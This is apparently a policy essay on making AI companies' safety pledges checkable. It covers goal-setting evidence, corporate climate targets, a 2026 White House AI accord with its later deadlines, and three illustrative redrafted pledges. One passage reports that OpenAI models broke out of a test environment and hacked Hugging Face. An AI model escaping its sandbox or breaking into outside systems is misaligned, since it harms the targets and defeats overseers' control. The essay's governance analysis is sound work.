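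Anecdotes like the one about Sears can't show how often targets do harm. But the 1980 review that Locke and Latham helped write already contained experimental evidence of people lowering their standards to reach a number. People who had to list a large number of "white, hard, edible objects" included more that were white but not very hard. People with hard goals for adding numbers estimated the answers more often. Schoolchildren with a quota of sentences wrote shorter sentences.

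They reached the number without having to lie, by loosening what counted towards it. This is also the main danger with safety targets. A company that has promised five evaluations by June can publish five easy ones, and one that has promised to define a safety level can write a vague paragraph.

Vague goals can even work better than specific ones in some settings. *Goals, strategies, and group performance* (van Mierlo and Kleingeld, 2010) reports two experiments in which groups built towers. Unexpectedly, groups with nonspecific goals cooperated and performed well, while groups whose members had individual targets did both poorly. The researchers concluded that a hard target for quantity may encourage risk-taking when people depend on one another and need both speed and accuracy. Those conditions are common in the weeks before an AI company releases a model.

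These results support choosing a target carefully and having someone check the quality of the work as well as the amount. They give weaker support to a public pledge with no target, because a company that defines its own best effort can lower its standards without anyone noticing.

### Targets without feedback

People also need feedback on their progress. Locke and colleagues compared studies in which people had a goal, feedback, both or neither. Neither a goal alone nor feedback alone improved performance.

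Some of the clearest evidence that targets work better with feedback comes from workplaces that took the feedback away. At Emery Air Freight, performance rose markedly when employees had a group target, a public display of their progress and their own daily records. When the display and records stopped, performance fell back to about where it had started, although the target remained. Similarly, workers who made and wrapped pastries and had a hard safety goal worked more safely while a graph on display showed their results, but returned to their old habits when it was removed.

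In a study of household electricity, only families with both a hard goal and feedback cut their use significantly. In a laboratory study, the correlation between people's goals and their performance was 0.60 with feedback and 0.01 without it. The reviewers admitted that no single study had tested all four combinations of goals and feedback, so the evidence is less complete than their firm conclusion suggests. Still, studies of quite different tasks found similar results.

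In these studies, the people doing the work received the feedback, and a company can track its own progress without showing it to outsiders. If Larkfield's managers want to hire 60 researchers, a monthly staff count may be all the feedback they need.

Outside checks matter more when managers no longer care about the target. Locke and colleagues note that a goal can hardly guide people who have rejected it. This may have happened with OpenAI's compute pledge, which Mira Murati reportedly considered unrealistic. More feedback to the researchers would not have helped, because other people controlled the chips.

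### What became of 1,041 climate targets

The best evidence on how companies treat their own dated promises comes from climate policy. In *Limited accountability and awareness of corporate emissions target outcomes*, Jiang, Kim and Lu (2025) studied 1,041 companies that had set targets for cutting their greenhouse gas emissions by 2020, using the companies' reports to CDP, an organisation that collects climate data. They included only targets that lasted more than three years and covered at least 80 percent of a company's direct emissions or of the emissions from the energy it bought. The average target was a cut of about 24 percent.

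A target counted as "disappeared" if a company stopped reporting on it before the final results were due and had not yet reached it. The researchers left out companies that stopped reporting to CDP altogether.

| Outcome | Companies | Issued a press release on the outcome | Received media coverage of the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Achieved | 633 (60.8%) | 12 | 48 |
| Failed | 88 (8.5%) | 0 | 3 |
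| Disappeared | 320 (30.7%) | 0 | 0 |

For example, Finnair, Finland's national airline, did not mention its 2020 target in its financial statements when that year arrived, according to Columbia News Service's *How Companies are Shifting Climate Goalposts and Evading Accountability* (2025). The airline had instead set new targets for 2025 and 2045.

Some companies may have dropped a target because they had adopted a more ambitious one. As a group, the companies whose targets disappeared cut emissions about as much as those that met their targets, but they were more likely to have been behind schedule in earlier years. Of the disappeared targets whose results the researchers could work out from reported emissions, 63.2 percent would have failed. If the same was true of all 320 disappeared targets, about 200 more companies missed their targets, and the real failure rate was about 28 percent.

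The pandemic doesn't explain most of the disappearances, since only 15 percent of them happened in 2020.

The failures received little attention. Jiang and colleagues found sustainability reports for 78 of the 88 companies that missed their targets, and only 26 of those companies acknowledged the failure. Only three received media coverage (FedEx, Kraft Heinz and Gildan Activewear), and all three were among the 26. Journalists apparently repeated what companies had admitted rather than checking the targets themselves.

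Companies that missed their targets saw no significant drop in share price, media sentiment or environmental ratings, and shareholders did not file significantly more environmental proposals. Yet announcing the targets had improved companies' media sentiment and environmental ratings.

Honest companies may even have done worse. After articles about their failures, Kraft Heinz's and FedEx's shares fell about 5.8 and 4.2 percent below what the researchers would have expected. Shareholders of both companies submitted environmental proposals the following year. Two cases can't prove that the coverage caused the falls, but they would give a manager who read about them a reason not to disclose a failure.

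In countries that required companies to report on the environment, 34 percent of the targets disappeared, compared with 22 percent elsewhere. The researchers suggest that companies under more pressure may find it less damaging to drop a target than to miss it. Alternatively, because the study relied on companies' own reports, companies elsewhere may have claimed successes they had not achieved.

The study also had no comparison group of companies with undated promises, so it can't show that the deadline caused the 633 successes. Companies with 2020 targets already had better environmental records than others that reported to CDP, and many might have made the same cuts anyway.

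### What a date achieves when nobody checks it

AI companies with safety pledges are fewer and more closely watched than these 1,041 companies. Garrison Lovely challenged Anthropic over ASL-4 on the day it released Claude Opus 4, and Fortune reported OpenAI's compute shortfall within a year of the pledge. But Fortune relied on insiders who were willing to talk, and interest in a pledge can fade long before its deadline.

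On this evidence, a deadline that nobody checks does little to make a company work harder. It may even do some harm, because naming a year makes a company look more serious whether or not it does the work.

A deadline makes it possible to check later whether a promise was kept. Jiang and colleagues could count 320 missing results because every company had said when its result was due. If the companies had promised to cut emissions "as quickly as practicable", the researchers could not have said which had failed, and a company that dropped the subject in 2018 would have looked the same as one still working on it. In July 2027 anyone can ask OpenAI for the result of its four-year alignment goal, even if nobody has mentioned the goal since 2024.

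## Rewriting a pledge so that it can be checked

Companies can add deadlines to a pledge after signing it. On 29 September 2026, six technology companies signed an AI accord at the White House that contained no dates, and 65 days later the same six accepted deadlines for parts of it. The first deadline is 31 December 2026, so in early December nobody knows yet whether they will meet it. But readers can use the two texts to compare the same promises with and without dates.

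### The accord of 29 September

The one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence is subtitled "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". Its title uses the term President Donald Trump prefers to "artificial intelligence". Trump signed it with Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Elon Musk, whose company is called xAI, SpaceXAI or SpaceX in news reports. The company's name matters because one of the promises concerns its board, and an outsider has to know which board to ask about.

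Tom's Hardware's *Top AI tech executives promise to ‘self-police’ AI development* gives most of the wording. Each company is supposed to have:

1. "robust internal controls" that monitor its models' capabilities and alignment in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and that stop models hacking or entering technical systems in unintended ways
2. an internal team that makes sure the controls work and that someone fixes any problems
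3. an independent outside auditor or evaluator that assesses whether the controls work as intended
4. an independent committee of the board that oversees all this and receives the reports

The companies wrote that they "believe each company should implement" the four layers, which is not quite a promise to implement them. The quotation comes from Homeland Security News Wire's *Trump's AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*, whose author used to negotiate binding agreements with companies for the US government's committee on foreign investment, CFIUS. The author says a government lawyer would immediately strike out both "believe" and "should", because nobody could ever prove such a statement false. A company that hired no auditor could still believe it should have one. The companies used "will" only near the end, where they agreed to "meet regularly to establish standards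 and best practices".

That literal reading is too lenient on the companies. They signed a document with "commitment" in its title beside a president who called it "morally binding", so the public could fairly take it as a promise, and many readers did. Business Standard's *US AI accord* reports that the companies "have committed" to working with an outside auditor, and the Cato Institute wrote that they "must" do all four things. But a company that later wants to escape the accord will quote its original verbs.

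Other reports changed the wording by accident. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* dropped the "un" from "unintended" and quoted the companies as saying that models should not access systems "in intended ways".

Most critics objected to what the companies left undefined. Luiza Jarovsky, who writes on AI governance, pointed out that the accord does not define "alignment" or "robust internal controls" or propose a way to measure them, according to Nautilus. Kimberlee Weatherall, a law professor at the University of Sydney, told the BBC that it lets companies define safety for themselves and sets no consequences for a breach. *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough* (Wheeler, 2026) objects that companies can still decide the scope and scale of their own oversight. The accord also names no common auditor or testing method, as Business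 Standard notes, so six auditors could each test something different and all report success.

The Cato Institute saw some of the same features as strengths. It liked that companies can choose an auditor without waiting for the government to license one, and that they can change their methods as the technology changes. It also argued that audits would help courts tell recklessness from an honest accident. Zuckerberg defended the accord more modestly, telling reporters that "this is a start".

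Cato's main criticism was that the accord does not limit the government either. If nobody has defined what makes a control robust, an administration that dislikes a company can decide that the company's controls are not robust. Cato worried that officials might punish a company with export controls as well as lawsuits. Companies therefore have their own reason to want precise promises, because they can prove that they kept them.

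### The deadlines of 3 December

On 3 December, members of the administration's AI task force met representatives of all six signers. CNA quotes much of the White House statement that followed. Folha de Pernambuco's *EUA* reports that the companies agreed to coordinate through the Frontier Model Forum, their industry association, and stressed that the controls need auditing standards. According to a Semafor report quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026), the meeting "adds heft to the agreement".

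| Part of the accord | What the companies agreed to, and by when | What is still open |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Announce a process for putting them in place by 31 December 2026; have minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027 | What "minimum" means, and when the controls must work |
| Internal team | Form it by 31 December 2026 | Its size, its powers and whether an existing team counts |
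| Outside auditor | Hire one by 31 December 2026 | When the first audit is due and who will see it |
| Board committee | "Aim to" have it meet by 31 January 2027 to review compliance | Whether a company that misses the date has broken anything |

These dates are an improvement. Before 3 December, a company could have gone without an auditor until 2028 and said it was still choosing one. On 1 January 2027, a reporter can ask each of the six companies for its auditor's name, and any company without one will be late.

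The deadline for the team is much less useful. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) notes that many AI developers already have internal safety teams. Those companies may be able to meet the deadline by pointing to existing staff.

Of the five things the companies agreed to do, only the announcement has to be public. A company could form its team, hire its auditor, adopt its standards and hold its board meeting without telling anyone outside. It could also falsely claim to have done these things, although the Federal Trade Commission might treat that as deception.

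Even the announcement might not include a deadline. CNA reports that the companies will announce "a process" for implementing the controls, which need not include any dates. Folha de Pernambuco describes a roadmap and a timetable. A timetable would give the most important missing date, which is when the controls must be working. The first thing to check in January is therefore whether each company has published a timetable or only described a process.

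The deadlines are also in an odd order, because the companies are due to hire auditors a month before they have minimum standards for the controls the auditors will assess. An auditor could use January to help decide how to test the controls, but a company might sign a contract in December that leaves out the difficult tests.

"Aim to" is reasonable for a research goal but hard to justify for a board meeting, which a company can schedule. If a company has appointed the committee and the meeting slips from 29 January to 5 February because a director is ill, the delay does little harm. But a company that hasn't chosen the committee members by the end of January could also say that it had aimed to hold the meeting on time.

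One change of wording may have narrowed the original promise. In September the companies wanted controls to stop models accessing systems in "unintended" ways, but the December statement uses the word "unexpected" instead. OpenAI's models had already broken out of a test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026. If models do something similar in 2027, a company could call it unintended but hardly unexpected, so the December wording might not cover it. The drafter probably meant the same thing by both words, but it would have been more careful to keep "unintended".

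The White House has not said what will happen to a company that misses a date, at least in any published account of the statement. It could, however, publish the results in a report that is already planned. Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force on 4 October and gave it 120 days to write about AI's risks and opportunities, so its report is due around 1 February 2027, a day after the last of the deadlines. The report could include a one-page list of what each company had done, though nobody has asked for one.

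### The Seoul deadline and Anthropic's roadmap

A company can technically meet a deadline with unfinished work. Companies that signed the Seoul commitments of 2024 had to publish their safety frameworks by the summit in France in February 2025. On 10 February, as the summit opened, xAI published a draft that applied only to models it was not yet developing. It said it would release a revised version within three months.

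xAI missed its three-month deadline of 10 May for revising its framework, and the Midas Project, a watchdog group, pointed this out within days. xAI published the finished framework on 20 August, 102 days late.

Without the Seoul deadline, xAI might not have published even a draft in February, and without its own three-month deadline, nobody could have said in May that it was late. Because the Seoul signers had not ruled out a draft, critics could argue about whether xAI had met the February deadline, but it had clearly missed the one in May.

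Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap, introduced in February 2026 with version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, sets goals for areas such as security and alignment, some of them with dates. Anthropic describes these as public goals rather than hard commitments, and has said it will openly grade its own progress. Anthropic can therefore miss a date without breaking its word, provided it reports the miss.

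This is an honest way to handle research that may fail, and a candid report of failure would be more useful than the silence that followed many corporate climate targets for 2020. But Anthropic sets the goals, can revise them and decides whether it has met them. Many of the things a safety roadmap covers, such as staff, records and security equipment, are within a company's control, so Anthropic could make firm promises about those and keep the looser form for discoveries. It could also ask an outsider to grade its progress, since companies sometimes grade their own work generously without meaning to.

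### What a redraft should add

By law, the agreements that CFIUS makes with companies must be effective, verifiable, monitorable, and enforceable. The former negotiator suggests judging the September accord by the same test. The test is also useful to drafters, because each criterion requires something different.

An effective promise changes what the company does, so the drafter should find out what the company already does before choosing a figure. The promise also needs an amount or a test that someone else can apply, so that it can be verified, and regular reports, so that it can be monitored. Wang and colleagues' proposal that each company report six months after signing would cover much of this, as would the periodic transparency reports that election campaigners asked for in June 2026.

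Whoever checks a pledge also needs access to the company. In September 2026 Amodei called for evaluators who work permanently inside AI companies, under a law that would also require transparency and outside audits, according to Nautilus. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed to accept embedded evaluators. They would be particularly useful for checking a promise that a company must keep before it trains a certain model, because they could see when training began. The accord's signers settled for an auditor, whom a company might invite in only once a year.

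The checker's independence is harder to ensure if the company chooses and pays the checker. According to Crowell & Moring, California has created a process for validating AI auditors, and Illinois now requires safety audits. A company could promise to use an auditor validated through California's process, even for work the law doesn't cover. It would give up some of the freedom that Cato praised, but readers would have more reason to trust the audit.

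Enforcement is the part of the CFIUS test that applies least well to voluntary pledges, because nobody has the kind of legal authority over them that the committee has over the deals it reviews. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, quoted by Duball, concluded that only legal liability, regulation and a change in the race between developers would reduce the risks.

Pascal may be right about the size of the effect, but a company can still name a consequence for itself when it makes the promise. It could agree to delay a release, make up missing research time or put a visible label on its product until it passes a test. Such a consequence works best if it starts automatically and costs the company about as much as it would save by missing the date. If the company refuses to carry it out, it has plainly broken a second promise that is easy to understand.

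The last addition is a rule for changing the pledge. Companies need one because a promise about AI written in 2026 may make little sense in 2029. The rule should require the company to keep the old wording public and to give notice of and reasons for any change, and it should bar changes to a duty that is about to fall due. Much of the dispute over ASL-4 was about whether Anthropic could revise its policy so late.

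### What precision costs

A company that knows people will check its target has a reason to choose an easy one. The deadline for internal safety teams may be an example. Publishing last year's figure beside the target helps, because readers can see how far the company has to go. But a company planning a pledge for 2028 could still get around this by keeping its 2027 figure low.

A company can also reach a hard target in a way that defeats its purpose, as people in the goal-setting experiments did. The usual remedy is to define what counts in more detail, but every added line gives the company's lawyers another point to dispute and makes the pledge harder for the public to read. It is often better for the checker to keep part of the test secret until the day of the test. For example, if a company does not know which edits a laboratory will make to its images, it has to build a watermark that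 survives most edits.

Tight deadlines can lead to rushed work. The December agreement gave the six companies 28 days, including the holidays, to hire an auditor. Some had probably started looking in September, but any that hadn't may pick whichever firm is available. A promise to hire an auditor in December and publish the auditor's first findings by June would have put more of the pressure on the audit itself.

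Governments worry most that precise wording will lose signatures. The September accord weakens that argument, because it had no dates and was less detailed than the commitments of 2023, yet only six companies signed it. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* lists Satya Nadella of Microsoft, Amazon's founder Jeff Bezos and executives from AMD and Palantir among those who attended but did not sign. They may have objected to the text, or perhaps nobody asked them to sign it.

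All six signers then accepted the dates in December. This suggests that a host who fears losing signatures can ask for dates at a second meeting, when leaving would be more embarrassing than staying. But the dates were undemanding, and the companies might have refused to promise to publish their audits. A host could also let each company enter its own figures on a common form. More companies would sign, and any that chose a very low number would have to do so in public.

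Companies that set targets together may also raise antitrust concerns. The law firm Crowell & Moring sees this risk in the signers' regular meetings on standards, and reports that plaintiffs have already sued over alleged coordination to "pace" AI development. An agreement on how to test a safeguard looks fairly safe. The companies can reduce the risk by choosing release dates separately, since agreeing on those looks more like rivals limiting competition, but they would still need legal advice.

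This is a reason to keep a pledge short, to be precise about two or three things that matter, and to leave the rest as goals. It doesn't justify leaving out a date for something the company controls.

### Three redrafted pledges

Each draft below starts from a real promise. The drafts are illustrations that no company has agreed to, and the figures are invented, so a company would need to replace them with its own.

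#### Research investment

In 2023 the White House signers promised to "prioritize research on societal risks posed by AI systems".

> *Illustration 1.* From 1 January 2027 to 31 December 2028, the company will use at least 4 percent of its computing power, measured over each half-year, for research on bias, privacy and other societal risks of AI. At least 50 full-time researchers will work on it. Content filtering, product testing and routine safety training do not count. Within 60 days of the end of each half-year, the company will publish the share of computing power used and the number of researchers, with a statement from an outside auditor who has checked its records. The first report will include the same figures for 2026. If the company misses the computing minimum, it will explain why and add the shortfall to the next half-year's minimum. It may change these terms after 90 days' public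 notice, but only for half-years that have not yet begun.

Suppose the invented company Larkfield had made the same promise about its research on deception. In the first year, it gave the research $20 million of computing, exactly 4 percent of its budget. In the second year, when the budget shrank, the minimum would have been $16 million. Larkfield spent $10 million and had only 40 researchers, so it would have missed both targets. Nobody would have had to compare the research with Larkfield's coding assistant or guess what "prioritise" meant.

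The draft also avoids the two main ambiguities in OpenAI's promise of 20 percent of its compute. The percentage applies to the compute the company uses in each half-year, and the minimum percentage stays the same throughout, so the company can't leave most of the work for the end.

A company whose research depends more on people than on computing should promise a share of its research spending instead. Either way, the auditor can confirm only what the company spent, not whether the research was any good, so the company should also publish a list of finished projects, including those that found nothing.

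#### Provenance tools

The same signers promised to "develop and deploy mechanisms" that would help users recognise AI-generated audio and visual content. This rewritten version covers only images, because a fair pass mark for audio or video would need separate evidence.

> *Illustration 2.* By 30 June 2027, every image made with the company's public products will carry a watermark, and anyone will be able to check an image for it free of charge. An outside laboratory will test the checker by that date and once a year afterwards. To pass, the checker must find the watermark in at least 95 percent of 10,000 marked images after each kind of ordinary edit, such as a screenshot, a crop or compression, and must flag no more than 100 of 100,000 unmarked photographs. The laboratory will choose the images and edits without telling the company beforehand, and will publish the results. If the company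 misses the date or fails a test, it will put a visible label on every new image until it passes. It may change its method at any time, but may lower the pass mark only if the laboratory agrees and publishes its reasons.

The pass mark of 95 percent is hard to reach but apparently possible, since it lies between the results Google DeepMind reported for SynthID and for the next best method under the worst edits it tried. The laboratory might still find that SynthID does worse on edits DeepMind did not choose.

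The limit on false alarms matches the rate DeepMind used. A company could promise a lower rate, at the risk of missing more marked images.

A determined forger could still defeat a watermark that passed this test. The draft promises only that the mark will survive what ordinary users do to pictures, because nobody has shown that a company could honestly promise more. The draft also doesn't require social networks to display a label when they find the mark, since the company generating the images usually doesn't run the networks.

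#### Defining a safety level

In 2023 Anthropic promised to define ASL-4 by the time it reached ASL-3. Any company that sorts its models into levels could redraft its pledge in this form.

> *Illustration 3.* The company will define its next safety level by 30 June 2027, or before it starts training a model with more than four times the effective compute of its most capable released model, whichever comes first. For each danger, the definition will state the capability, at least one test with a pass mark, and the safeguards that a model reaching the level will need. Two outside evaluators will separately apply the definition to ten sets of test results, including at least five close calls that a third evaluator has chosen. The definition is finished when they agree on at least nine of the ten. The company will publish it with the evaluators' report, and will give a government testing institute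 any details too dangerous to publish. The company will not start training a model above the compute threshold until the definition is finished. The evaluators will publish the date training starts. Any change to these terms applies only to models whose training begins after the company publishes the change.

The two due dates protect against different problems. If AI progress is fast, the definition is due before the more capable model exists. If the company is slow to admit that it has reached the compute limit, the definition is still due on the calendar date.

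The ten cases fix the meaning of "define" so that the company can't reinterpret it. A threshold worded as loosely as CBRN-4 would probably fail this test. Evaluators who tossed coins would agree on nine or more of the ten cases about 1 percent of the time, so a pass is unlikely to be luck. But if all the cases were obvious, evaluators could agree on every one even under a poor definition, so someone other than the company has to choose the borderline cases.

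Under this draft's rule, Anthropic's 31 March 2025 decision to drop its duty to define the ASL-4 tests would not have applied to Claude Opus 4 if that model's training had already begun. Anthropic could still have dropped the duty for later models after explaining why.

Under the draft, a disagreement between two evaluators about a borderline case could halt a company's training. That would be expensive, and the company might object. It can reduce the risk by starting on the definition a year early and testing it on results from its existing models. It could also ask for a weaker consequence, such as delaying the model's release instead of its training, but then a thief could steal the model before anyone had decided what safeguards it needed.

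Two evaluators can also agree when they apply a definition that sets the threshold for danger in the wrong place. Their agreement shows only that outsiders can tell whether a model has crossed the threshold. The company would still have to defend where it set the threshold, and critics could challenge the published test.
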